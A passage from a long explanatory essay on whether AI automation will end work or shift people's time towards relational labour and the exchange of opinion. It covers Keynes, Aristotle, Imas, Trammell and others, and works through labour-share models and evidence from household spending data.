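# Will AI End Work, or Will Free Time Go to Relational Labour and the Exchange of Opinion?

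## The question and the two answers to it

Economists and philosophers have long argued about what people would do if machines did most of the work. The best-known forecast is in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), in which the British economist John Maynard Keynes looked beyond the Great Depression, then in its early stages. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough.

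A fourfold rise over a century requires compound growth of about 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1%. Keynes guessed that capital might grow by 2% a year and thought that technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1% a year. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. He expected temporary "technological unemployment", because people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it.

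Keynes's prediction that riches would bring short hours also depended on a claim about wants. He split human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level of wealth. But he thought absolute needs could be fully met, and that people would then turn their energies to non-economic purposes. He kept a fifteen-hour week because people trained to strive would be miserable with nothing to do. Society should therefore share out whatever work remained, and three hours a day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us".

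That left what Keynes called mankind's "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom. He saw the idle rich as the "advance guard" of the age of leisure and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" at it. He felt sure, though he gave hardly any reason, that everyone else would do better with a little more experience.

Working hours did not fall on schedule. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, dates the end of the decline to the 1980s. AI has revived the question. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed a four-sentence open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large-scale job losses among the risks (Hürriyet Daily News, *Economists warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*).

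### The liberation view

One answer is that machines will free people from necessary work, and that this is good news. Necessary work here means work that people do because they, or society, need the income or the output. Leisure means the time left after paid work, housework, care of others and personal care such as sleeping and washing. Researchers define these terms differently, and the differences matter.

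Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, give the boldest current version. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human labour as soon as possible, so they are not neutral. They accept that full automation, in which machines can produce every good and service that does not by definition need a human, would push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. But they argue that people also live on investments, rents and government transfers, and that an economy with trillions of digital workers would have far more to hand out. They calculate that if output rose tenfold and US tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

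Those who expect AI to end work draw two comparisons. The first is with Qatar, where citizens make up about 6% of the workforce, migrants make up the rest, and citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Humanity would be in the citizens' position, with machines in place of the migrants. The second is with child labour. Once machines had made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work and lawmakers banned the practice. Future societies may come to see adult work the same way.

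Both comparisons have limits. Qatari citizens live well because the state treats them as the people it exists to serve, and ordinary people might not keep that position once nobody needed their labour. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracy rests in part on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that this bargain may fail when the need goes. Most of the children's freed time went into compulsory schooling, which replaced one organised duty with another, so their case is a good precedent for the end of a kind of work but a weak one for a life of free choice.

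Barnett and colleagues briefly suggest that people might use their free hours to educate themselves, play games, socialise, solve puzzles or travel. Amodei says more in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he argues that a task does not become pointless just because an AI could do it better. Hardly anyone is the world's best at anything, and few people mind. His own examples are video games, swimming, walking and talking to friends, all without economic value, and he concludes that "meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". He is much less optimistic about jobs, and finds it harder to say how people would get an income and what role they would have if they could no longer contribute much to production.

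The political left has its own version. In *After work*, Waite (2024) quotes the writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who insist that a world after work would not be idle, since people already put effort into instruments, sport and games. Waite also quotes the academic James Smith, who saw no creative renaissance during the Covid lockdowns. In Smith's view, most people gamed, posted, scrolled and binge-watched. This is an impression rather than survey evidence, and lockdown is a poor test of life without work because it took away most of the company people would have sought out.

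These ideas go back to Aristotle, who imagined in the *Politics* a shuttle that could weave by itself and remarked that master craftsmen would then need no servants, and masters no slaves. He also observed that masters who could afford stewards left the household to them and took up philosophy or politics. Later in the work, he ranked leisure above occupation, called it the purpose of occupation, and asked what people ought to do with it. He rejected amusement, since it would make play the end of life, and preferred study for its own sake. He meant this for free men whose comfort depended on slaves.

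In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denies that the politician is at leisure, because political activity aims at something beyond itself, such as authority and honour. By this standard, a person who spends the whole day arguing in order to be admired has no leisure, and much of the rival view is about such people.

### The rival view

The other answer starts from the needs that Keynes set aside. If people want to stand above their neighbours, or want their neighbours' attention, getting richer will not satisfy them, and they will shift their effort to whatever supplies standing and attention. Economists call a good positional if people value it for how their share compares with others'. A front-row seat is one example, and machines cannot provide one for everyone, however many chairs they make.

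In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending will shift towards a "relational sector". He defined this on the Dwarkesh Podcast as everything that buyers value partly because a person was involved. Its workers include nurses, teachers, therapists, performers, craftspeople and hospitality workers. In his forecast, the sector could employ a great many people even if wages took a smaller share of national income.

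Relational labour is any activity, paid or unpaid, whose value depends partly on a human doing it. A paid carer does relational labour, and so does a daughter who sits with her father. Only the carer belongs to Imas's sector, because it includes only paid work.

Some people accept the forecast but dislike it. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), reports an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what is left when machines can do the rest, and fears that it is right. Collier argues that paid work lets adults earn respect for what they do, and that where respect depends on belonging to a group, people put a great deal of energy into policing who belongs. Amodei instead suspects that the demand for a human touch is too small to employ nearly everyone, and points out that many people already find it easier to talk to an AI about their personal problems than to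 a therapist.

Amodei and Imas both expect other people to matter most to us in a rich, automated world. They disagree about whether spending on relational labour will be large enough to keep most people in jobs.

The idea that much of the freed time will go to opinions has a less substantial source, an aside near the end of Imas's essay. To see whether labour will stay a substantial part of the economy, Imas suggests looking at what billionaires do with their time and money now. They buy handmade clothes and art, eat hand-prepared food, and spend a lot of time, maybe too much, on various platforms "trying to make sure that their thoughts are heard and discussed". He thanks Tom Cunningham for the point about billionaires. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could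 do everything people can.

The observation seems right, but it is weak evidence. Imas gives no figures for it. Billionaires are few and unusual, and many of them still run companies, so some of their posting may be marketing. Philip Trammell, an economist who commented under the essay, objected to predicting the future from what rich people do today, because by then there will be new things to spend money on. The same objection applies to time, since there will also be new ways to spend it.

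The number of people who can have a large audience is also limited. Opinion exchange means time spent voicing, hearing and contesting views, in person, in the media or online, and most of that time goes to hearing them. If everybody addressed ten listeners for an hour a day, everybody would have to listen for ten hours a day. A billionaire can have an audience because most people don't have one. If talk does absorb the free hours of whole populations, most of those hours will have to go to listening and reading, or to small groups where people take turns. AI could do the listening, but Imas's billionaires want other human beings to hear them.

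### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether human labour is still in demand, whether people choose to do less of it if it is, and what they do with the hours they gain.

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. Keynes thought people would always find new uses for labour eventually, and expected a short week because people would have enough and choose to work less. Barnett and colleagues also predict more free time, but because demand for human labour disappears, with little choice involved. Imas's model is about demand, while his example of billionaires who post without pay is evidence about how people use time. Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, deals only with demand. So does *What will remain for people to do*, which argues that some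 paid tasks would survive even if machines could do everything, partly because people may prefer a human. People could work ten hours a week at high wages, or stay as busy as ever after their labour had lost all its market value.

The word "work" is also ambiguous, because whether an activity counts as work can depend on whether it is paid and whether the person needs the money. Suppose a retired teacher hosts a discussion of the week's news, without pay, every Thursday evening in a room at the local library. This counts as leisure, though a time-use researcher might file it under volunteering. Then somebody passes a hat round and collects £40. The host has a pension and does not need the money, so the evening now brings in pay without being necessary work. If the pension later turns out to be too small and the host comes to depend on a salary from the library, the evening becomes necessary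 work.

The people who attend notice no difference between the three arrangements. They come because a person listens to them and remembers what they argued last week, so all three are both relational labour and opinion exchange. If ten thousand hosts moved from the first arrangement to the third, employment figures would show a boom in the relational sector, even though the Thursday meetings had not changed. If the hosts moved back, leisure would appear to have grown.

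Other people draw the line elsewhere. *Aristotle on Work vs. Leisure* explains that for Aristotle it depended on whom the act was for. Something done for oneself or one's friends was free, but the same thing done for others could look like the act of a hired labourer or a slave. Liz Fouksman, a researcher at King's College London whom Waite interviewed, is sympathetic to counting unpaid care as work, and doubts that parents would want to automate even the night feeds. The philosopher Adrian Johnston, in *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth* (2026), thinks that people already mistake unpaid work for play whenever they use their phones, because their posts and attention earn money for someone else. If the teacher streamed the Thursday discussion on a social platform, Johnston would presumably say that the host and everyone else in the room were now working for the platform.

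Different evidence bears on each question. We can learn about demand for human labour from household spending, employment records and experiments in which people are asked to pay extra for a human. Data on AI in use also help, but they describe current AI and can't settle what happens under full automation. Statistics on working hours are harder to interpret, because hours fall both when people want more free time and when employers want fewer workers. Lottery wins and basic income trials avoid this problem because they give a few people money while the demand for their labour stays the same, so any change in hours is a choice. Time diaries, in which people record what they did during a single day, show how people spend their time. So do studies of people who don't need to work, but these people live among others who do need to work, and can hire them.

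## Theory: whether human labour keeps a price once machines can do everything

Every year, part of a country's income goes to people for their work, and the rest goes to people who own machines, buildings, land and companies. Economists call all of that property capital, and they call the fraction of income that goes to work the labour share. It has held up well so far. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the owners' fraction in developed countries at between 20% and 40% historically, even though machines took over one task after another. (Patel hosts the podcast on which Imas defined the relational sector.)

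Trammell and Patel point out that machines have always needed people. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less for its owner, while workers become scarce and earn more. Once robots can swing the hammers, labour is no longer scarce, and owners can keep adding machines without reducing what each one earns. Trammell and Patel expect the owners' share of income to then climb towards 100%.

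### Why the standard models end at zero

Trammell's Forethought essay opens with half a dozen well-known models of automation and growth, and in all of them labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. He compares robots to non-Italians, who together earn far more than Italians because there are so many more of them. If robots can do whatever people do, and come to outnumber people, the robots' owners will collect most of the income.

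*Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2020) sets out conditions under which labour's share of national income must fall towards zero. Its model economy has many goods and occupations, and workers can retrain and move away from threatened jobs. The most important condition is that robots and machines can produce more robots at a limited cost, without human help. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome depends on how much human work one unit of robot service can replace. If it replaces half a unit or less, making robots is never profitable, and workers keep 50% of national income permanently. If it replaces more than half, and some households are patient enough to keep saving, growth makes labour scarce and wages rise until automation is worthwhile. Every growing industry then automates, and the labour share falls towards zero. The threshold of one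 half is specific to the example's numbers, but the general proof follows the same logic.

Ray and Mookherjee's proof also assumes that very rich people have what economists call homothetic tastes, meaning that they divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however much richer they get. If rich people's tastes instead kept moving towards whatever humans are best placed to provide, workers could keep a share of income indefinitely. Ray and Mookherjee list this among the ways workers could avoid the proof's conclusion, and treat it as luck.

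Later models have mostly kept the gloomy result. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, the owners' share converges to 100% whether the tasks in production are complements or substitutes. Imas in effect claims that the lucky pattern of tastes is part of human nature.

### Imas's mechanism

Imas begins with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Food became cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, so they spent the savings on other things. Workers moved into factories and then into services to meet that demand.

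Imas expects AI to repeat this with most of what the economy now produces. When AI automates the production of ordinary goods, their prices fall, and anyone with an income can buy more. People spend most of this gain on goods with a high income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1%. A good with an elasticity above 1 is a luxury, and its share of the budget grows as people get richer. If those luxuries mostly involve human beings, spending and jobs move towards them. Their prices also rise relative to everything else, since a nurse or a violinist can't speed up the way a factory can, and this increases their share of spending further. He relies on research that attributes over three quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices.

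To explain why people might never have enough human service the way they eventually have enough bread, Imas borrows from René Girard, the French theorist of desire, who held that we want things because other people want them. Imas adds that we want them more when others can't have them, and his experiments on exclusivity support this. Like Keynes's relative needs, the desire to own what others lack, such as an Armani suit, can keep people spending however rich they get.

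Only part of a job needs to be relational. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a podcast with Patel, Imas gives the example of a doctor, who spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines could take over all of that, but if patients would still pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them through it, that part of the job would belong to the relational sector. His other example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and went back to hiring more baristas per store. This suggests that some people like to be served by a human, but it is weak evidence of how much they would pay, because it is one company at a time when baristas are still cheap relative to what customers earn.

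Comparative desire explains why people want scarce things, but not why they would choose human labour over other scarce things, such as a private beach. Imas accepts in a footnote that a great deal of income may also go to land, energy and computing power. His forecast holds only if people want exclusive things and also want them to come from human beings.

He predicts only which sectors will gain spending and workers in rich countries, and says explicitly that the labour share may shrink. He is much less sure about poor countries that live by making commodities for rich ones. The accounting in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), where the labour-intensive sector is public services, helps show how labour-intensive sectors can gain spending and workers while the labour share shrinks. An economy's labour share is the average of its sectors' labour shares, weighted by spending on each.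 Automation lowers this average, and a shift of spending towards labour-intensive services raises it.

Suppose ordinary goods take 80% of spending and pay 60% of their revenue to workers, while human services take the other 20% and pay workers 80%. The labour share is then 64%. If AI cuts the workers' share of revenue from ordinary goods to 10%, and human services grow to half of all spending, the labour share falls to 45%, even though the relational sector has grown as Imas predicts. Human services would have to take 77% of spending to bring it back to 64%.

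In one place Imas makes a stronger claim, that the nature of demand for relational goods will ensure that labour remains a substantial part of the economy. Past shifts from farms to factories to offices can't establish this, because machines still needed people in all of them.

### How a mild taste for human goods could take over the economy

Trammell disagrees with Imas in the end, but his Forethought essay contains what may be the best argument for Imas's side. It concerns human-intrinsic goods, his name for goods that by definition need a human, such as a concert by human performers. He describes a person's wellbeing with the formula

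u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and L is the quantity of human labour each person consumes. The terms e^−K and e^−L shrink towards zero as the quantities grow, so machine goods can add at most 10 units of wellbeing and human goods at most 1. This is not a person obsessed with the human touch. They could live well without any, and even the first bit of human service is worth only a tenth as much to them as the first bit of machine output.

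In a competitive market, prices are proportional to marginal utilities, the wellbeing that one more unit of each good adds. One more machine good adds 10e^−K, and one more unit of labour adds e^−L. Each person has one unit of labour to offer, so L is 1 and the marginal utility of labour is e^−1, or about 0.37. Multiplying each quantity by its price gives the spending on each good, and the labour share is the fraction of total spending that goes to labour.

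| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more machine good | Spending on machine goods | Spending on labour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

People in this economy own more and more machine goods but spend almost nothing on them, because an additional one is worth so little. Once doubling the number of machine goods cuts the value of the next one by more than half, total spending on them falls as their number grows. The labour share in this example falls until K = 1 and then rises. A labour share that is falling today could therefore still rise to nearly 100% later.

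Under the formula, human service is also a luxury. With K at 5, people whose budget is less than about 38% of the average buy no human labour, and the very rich spend about five sixths of their budgets on it. Trammell thinks most economists miss this possibility because their models, for convenience, treat everything produced as a single good called output, which people can either consume or turn into machines. In such a model, a labour shortage that limits consumption also limits the building of machines. In reality, robots might build more robots very quickly while the number of violinists stays the same.

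### Trammell's reasons for expecting the opposite

The formula treats machine goods as one substance that people get tired of. Trammell thinks this is a mistake, because companies keep inventing new goods. He gives the example of Coca-Cola, which chooses how much Coke to make and is the only company legally allowed to make it. Workers would be in a weaker position, since they can't collectively choose the supply that earns them the most. Yet Coca-Cola Original has fallen from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, because Americans bought far more soda and rivals responded by creating new drinks.

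He applies the same reasoning to a much longer period. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually own enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of what people spend, because people found new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could have replaced.

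Trammell builds this into the formula by letting N stand for the range of things that machines can make, so that wellbeing becomes N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L). The labour share then depends heavily on how quickly N grows. If K rises from 1 to 100 and N grows just as fast, the labour share falls from 50% to 1%, but if N grows only from 1 to 10, the share rises to 99%. In this formula, Trammell's forecast holds only if invention almost keeps up with the accumulation of machines, and a steady stream of new products is compatible with either outcome. Imas told Patel that economists don't even have good data on how demand responds to prices, so measurement is unlikely to settle the matter yet.

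Imas replies that artisans lost their customers when most people were poor and a cheap machine-made chair was good enough, and that richer people might choose differently. He also thinks performers are too narrow a group to judge by, since the sectors he calls relational employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure supports him less than it seems to, because many of those people have jobs that no machine can yet do. It doesn't show how many customers would insist on a human if a machine could do the work.

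New goods also lead Trammell to distrust forecasts based on how rich people live now. Someone who studied a person in medieval England with forty times the average income could not have predicted how an American on $40,000 a year spends money.

Coke may be a bad stand-in for people. Most drinkers will accept another cold, sweet drink, but a lonely person may not accept a robot in place of a friend. Imas told Patel that people replaced horses because they only cared about getting somewhere, and that his own forecast fails if humans turn out to be like horses. Trammell grants that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and that it might be impossible, however much is spent, to produce a machine spectacle people prefer to Messi. But he doubts that these cases are typical of what people buy.

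Human labour will compete with new products and with other things that stay scarce, such as minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths and anything under patent. Trammell notes that mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. So if something scarce comes to dominate the economy, human performance doesn't start with an advantage.

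Some goods hold their value because people use them to outdo each other. If one side in a lawsuit hires better lawyers, the other side wants them too, and both may keep spending without either gaining an advantage. Trammell calls these contest goods, and includes weapons, hacking, marketing and "religious, political, or philosophical evangelism". Evangelism matters for the exchange of opinion because a rich person who wants to win people over could spend a fortune on machines that write, argue and advertise. Public argument might then absorb a large part of the economy's money while employing hardly anyone. This may not happen, because in some contests extra spending eventually stops helping. Once both sides in a lawsuit have prepared well enough, the evidence decides the case, and the share of income that goes to law would shrink.

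Trammell responds to the argument from status that people can compete through wealth itself. Billionaires already buy sports teams and start rocket companies partly for the glory, and some may care mostly about their position in the wealth rankings. Such people save more than those who spend their money on tailors and private concerts, so over time they own more of everything and their tastes count for more. In principle, two such rivals could push the labour share to zero. Imas told Patel that the rich have historically accumulated money to be admired, and have then spent it on things like libraries. Patel replied that they do this because they die, and Trammell added that heirs and foundations have broken up past fortunes. So the labour share might depend on whether the very rich find a way to live for ever, or at least to control their money after death.

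The objection that bears most on free time concerns the hours that human goods take up. Buying a machine-made chair takes no part of anyone's evening, but a concert does. Trammell writes a second formula for this:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on something human-intrinsic, and they spend the rest enjoying machine-made things of quality N. Each hour with a human gives 1 unit of wellbeing, and each hour with machines gives N(1 − e^−K). When N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, people want no human goods, even free ones. In Trammell's example, someone who prefers riding alone in a Waymo would not switch to a human driver even if that ride were free.

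This result is all-or-nothing only because, in the formula, the thousandth hour with a person is worth as much as the first. The first hours probably matter most. If we replace the final L with 2√L and call the value of an hour with machines Q, a person gives 1/Q² of their time to human goods once Q passes 1. That is a quarter of their time when Q is 2, and 1% when Q is 10. Human company would then remain a small part of life, which still supports Trammell's view of the economy.

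The formula also assumes that people must choose between humans and machines hour by hour, but they often enjoy both at once, as when friends eat a robot-cooked dinner together. Trammell accepts that technology can make human events better, as modern sound equipment does for concerts, but he sees no reason why it would improve them more than it improves events without humans.

### Status when goods are free

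Alfano and Maffettone make a purer version of the status argument in *A world without work: Status, technological change and the future of employment* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2025). They think debates about automation focus on how companies produce things and neglect what people will want to buy.

They make three claims about status. Nobody can buy it directly, so people have to display something that others will notice. One person can gain it only if somebody else loses it. Competition for it gets fiercer as a society grows richer, because people who have met their material needs spend more of their money on standing out.

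Alfano and Maffettone then imagine a machine that makes any good, and most services, for nothing. At first only some people have one, but once everybody does, the price of ordinary goods falls to zero. A pair of Prada trainers that costs €870 today would impress nobody, since anyone could have an identical pair. But each person still has only 24 hours in a day, so people who want to stand out will look for goods and services that contain other people's time. Those people will want something in return, and since the machine supplies everything else, the most valuable thing anyone can offer is their own time. Alfano and Maffettone conclude that work, wages and money would all survive.

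Alfano and Maffettone argue convincingly that free goods make poor status symbols, but the step from there to jobs is less secure. If people trade time for time and everyone's hour is worth the same, anyone who wants ten hours of service has to provide ten hours of it, and nobody ends up above anybody else. Buying human time raises a person's standing only if their own time is worth more than other people's, so that a famous singer can swap one hour for twenty hours of a cook's. Alfano and Maffettone do expect this kind of inequality. But the cook already has free food and housing, and would need some other reason to work those twenty hours, such as wanting to hear the singer.

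People can also gain status without buying anything, by being funny, beautiful or unusually good at chess, or by winning arguments in front of an audience. Alfano and Maffettone assume that consumption will remain an important way to compete for status. If it doesn't, the same rivalry would fill people's free time without creating any jobs, and the argument would be a better reason to expect people to spend their time talking than working for pay.

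Other things besides human time would also stay scarce. Alfano and Maffettone themselves use Van Gogh's paintings as an example of a good that economic growth can't multiply, and the originals would stay just as rare if a machine could make perfect copies. They admit that the argument would fail if the machine could replicate human beings.

One of their examples arguably counts against their argument. The shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt offers embroidered initials that make machine-made shirts look handmade. Customers like the appearance of human work, but many will accept an imitation. If a machine can fake the human touch perfectly, a buyer who wants to show off needs proof that a person was involved. That proof may be easy to provide for a waiter or a masseur, who has to be in the room, and much harder for a shirt.

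### High wages with a tiny labour share

Wages can rise even as the labour share falls close to zero, because total wages are total output multiplied by the labour share. If output grows a hundredfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 1%, wages rise by two thirds. If output grows only tenfold and the share falls to 5%, wages fall by about a sixth. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, workers can keep moving into occupations that have not yet been automated, and their pay can grow without limit while their share of national income falls towards zero.

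Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that theory alone can't tell us whether wages will rise or fall. Even if a robot could do someone's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, Trammell argues, employers would not necessarily stop hiring people, because the price of a kilowatt-hour would rise if it could produce that much. Adding robots that can do everything is like adding people, and a country with twice as many people need not pay any of them less, as long as its equipment grows along with the population.

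Wages do fall if adding robots leaves each worker, human or robot, with less land and fewer raw materials to work with. They can also fall if owners stop investing in tools for people because machines that work alone bring higher returns. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes similar opposing effects within jobs, where fewer tasks need a person but AI helps people do more in those that remain.

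Some evidence suggests that labour's share of income can already fall while wages rise. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and more automation would lower it further while raising average wages. Workers in particular sectors could still lose out. Economists also disagree about the decline, and Imas told Patel about work suggesting that it comes from changes in accounting.

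Whether the wage or labour's share of income matters more depends on what people want to buy. For food, clothes and medicine, a high wage is enough, however much the owners of machines earn. But labour's share matters more when workers bid against people who live off capital for things whose supply can't grow, such as human attention. At K = 10 in the table above, an hour's pay buys about 800 times as many machine goods as it would if labour and machine goods cost the same, but it still buys only one hour of somebody else's labour. With a labour share of 5%, the owners of capital have nineteen times as much to spend as all workers put together.

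Trammell points out that the labour share could stay high merely because a few star entertainers earn vast sums, while everyone else's wages shrink to a tiny share of national income. Demand for human-intrinsic goods would then keep the labour share up but do little for most people looking for a job.

### Who could afford human services

All of this assumes that people will have money to spend. One reader commented that Imas's essay assumes the gains from AI will reach the population, and doubted that they would in the United States. If machines replace most workers, those workers can't pay for therapists and handmade furniture without a share of those gains.

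Imas had already explored an extreme version of this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners eat fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, so the workers move to the coconut groves, and then machines take over that work too. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners each eat ten fish and ten coconuts a day and want no more, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

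His equation for this is

Y = κ0(P) / (1 − AMPC(s_L))

Y is output, and κ0(P) is the baseline amount households buy regardless of income. This amount rises as prices P fall, up to a limit. AMPC is the fraction of each extra dollar that the average household spends. It depends on the labour share s_L because workers spend a larger fraction of what they get than owners do. One person's spending is another person's income, so a higher AMPC means each dollar of baseline spending leads to more output.

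Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, AMPC is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. If AI cuts the labour share to 5%, AMPC falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, so output drops to about 52, even though the economy could make far more. To keep output at 100, baseline spending would have to double.

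Imas doesn't think output will collapse in this way, and neither does Trammell, who told him the conditions were implausible. Owners would have to reach a firm limit on what they want and also stop investing what they don't spend. Patel added that it would be very strange for investors to stop building data centres just as AI became able to do everything. Imas also expects that governments would act long before output collapsed. His main answer is comparative desire. Owners who have enough fish may still want a better cook than their neighbours have, so they'll keep spending, and the money will go to people.

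This answers the worry about collapse better than it answers the reader's objection. In Imas's reply, the displaced workers sell relational services to the owners. On the island, the ten owners would have to employ ten people each. Workers would then have wages and could hire one another, but only as long as money kept arriving from the owners. Patel put a related difficulty to Imas. Workers spend part of what they earn from serving each other on machine-made goods, and that money leaves the human economy because machines don't buy human services. Owners would have to return it by buying those services themselves, which they won't do if they prefer to buy more machines.

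Relational work may also pay badly if too many people move into it. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which people produce either software or "prayers", a stand-in for therapy, coaching and other personal services that machines can't provide. As old software piles up, companies need fewer programmers, who move into prayers and lower wages there. Young people then save less, and the country builds less capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below where it started, with wages down by 25%. If people in the model save much more of their income, the same technology makes everyone permanently better off.

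*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of households with different skills and savings. Automation raises total consumption by about 18% in one scenario, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than before, because they depend on wages and own hardly any of the machines. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no shares. The wealth that poorer families do have is mostly home equity, and a cheap house contributes little to an automated economy.

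Imas's preferred remedy is to give everyone a stake in the machines. A national fund could own shares and pay dividends to all citizens, as Alaska's oil fund already does. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, so that a scam or a bad month couldn't leave anyone with no income. On the island, the workers would own part of the fishing nets and the coconut harvesters. They could then pay each other to cook, teach or sing without waiting for one of the ten owners to want a servant. They could also decide they had enough fish and do these things for each other for free.

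## Spending and employment records: whether richer households buy more human service

Whether people would keep paying one another in an automated economy depends on what they want once they have more money. Economists infer this from two kinds of records. They use household surveys to compare what richer and poorer families buy in the same place and year, when both face roughly the same prices. They use sector accounts to track how many people work in farming, manufacturing and services as a country gets richer over several decades.

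Spending and employment records don't show why people buy a service. If a family pays a nursery $1,000 a month, its budget shows the $1,000, but not whether the parents would have accepted a robot for $900. The records can show that richer people buy more services and that these services employ more people, but Imas's argument also requires that buyers want a person to do the work.

### Income and prices

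Two things could have moved people out of farming and into services: the falling price of food, and rising incomes, which shift spending even if no price changes. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, try to separate the two. *Econometrica* published the paper in 2021, and Imas builds his forecast on it. Their main equation is

log(S/M) = (1 − σ) log(p_S/p_M) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) log C + constant

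S and M are the shares of spending on services and manufactured goods, p_S and p_M are their prices, and C is total consumption adjusted for prices. σ measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. If σ is below 1, they switch so little that the share of spending on whatever has become more expensive rises. ε measures how the split between services and manufactured goods changes as people get richer. At ε = 1 it doesn't change, and above 1 spending moves from manufactured goods towards services. A matching equation covers food.

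Many older formulas assume that everyone needs a minimum amount of food, so the effect of income almost disappears once people are rich. This equation assumes that the effect never disappears, which favours Imas's argument. To test that assumption, Comin and colleagues estimated ε separately for American households above and below the median income. The shift towards services was slightly weaker in the richer half, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

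In American household surveys from 1999 to 2010, with prices held fixed, a 1% rise in a household's total spending went with a rise of 0.37% in spending on food at home, 0.83% on manufactured goods and 1.20% on services. At these rates, a household that doubled its budget would spend about 30% more on food at home and 130% more on services, and the services share of an average budget would rise from 61% to just under 70%. Surveys from India produced very similar estimates, although the average Indian household spent 52% of its budget on food and the average American household 12%.

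Comin and colleagues also studied 39 countries over several decades after the Second World War, and found that rising spending shifted demand towards services less strongly there. The elasticity of services was 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 but only 1.04 in the Netherlands. The Dutch figure is lower partly because elasticities weighted by budget shares must average 1, so a category that already takes most of the budget can't have an elasticity far above 1. At 1.04, doubling Dutch spending would raise the share of services from, say, 70% to 72%. The richest countries have therefore already made most of the move from goods to services, and Imas's forecast depends on which services people choose next.

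### How much the 75% figure shows

Imas writes that income effects account for over 75% of the observed patterns of structural change. Comin and colleagues gave that number in a 2019 draft, but their 2020 manuscript has "over 73%". They calculated how much of the predicted change in employment within countries income and prices could each explain alone. For farming relative to manufacturing, income explained 98% and prices 2%. For services relative to manufacturing, income explained 84% and prices 27%. The services figures add up to more than 100% because incomes and prices moved together, and giving all of the overlap to prices leaves 73% for income.

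The 73% is cautious in that respect, but it is a share only of the changes that the equation predicts. In a separate check, the equation explained 29% of the movement in employment shares within countries. This was about twice as much as two rival formulas explained, but it leaves plenty of room for other causes. Imas's wording makes the result sound stronger than it is.

The split between income and prices also depends on the formula used. The economist Timo Boppart studied American services with a different formula and found that income and prices mattered about equally. In his formula, people become less willing to switch between services and other things as the economy grows, which automatically gives prices a larger role. Comin and colleagues tested this by generating artificial data from their own formula and analysing the data with both. Prices seemed to matter four times as much under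 Boppart's formula as under theirs.

A bigger problem for Imas is that services include rent, electricity and television subscriptions as well as nursing and haircuts. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy into nine sectors, demand rose fastest with income in finance, insurance and real estate. It rose more slowly in community, social and personal services, which are closer to what Imas has in mind. They left out government services because a third of the observations were missing, and this probably removed a good deal of public schooling and health care. The paper therefore provides good evidence that richer people want different things, but little evidence on whether they want more human attention.

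### Why labour's share fell anyway

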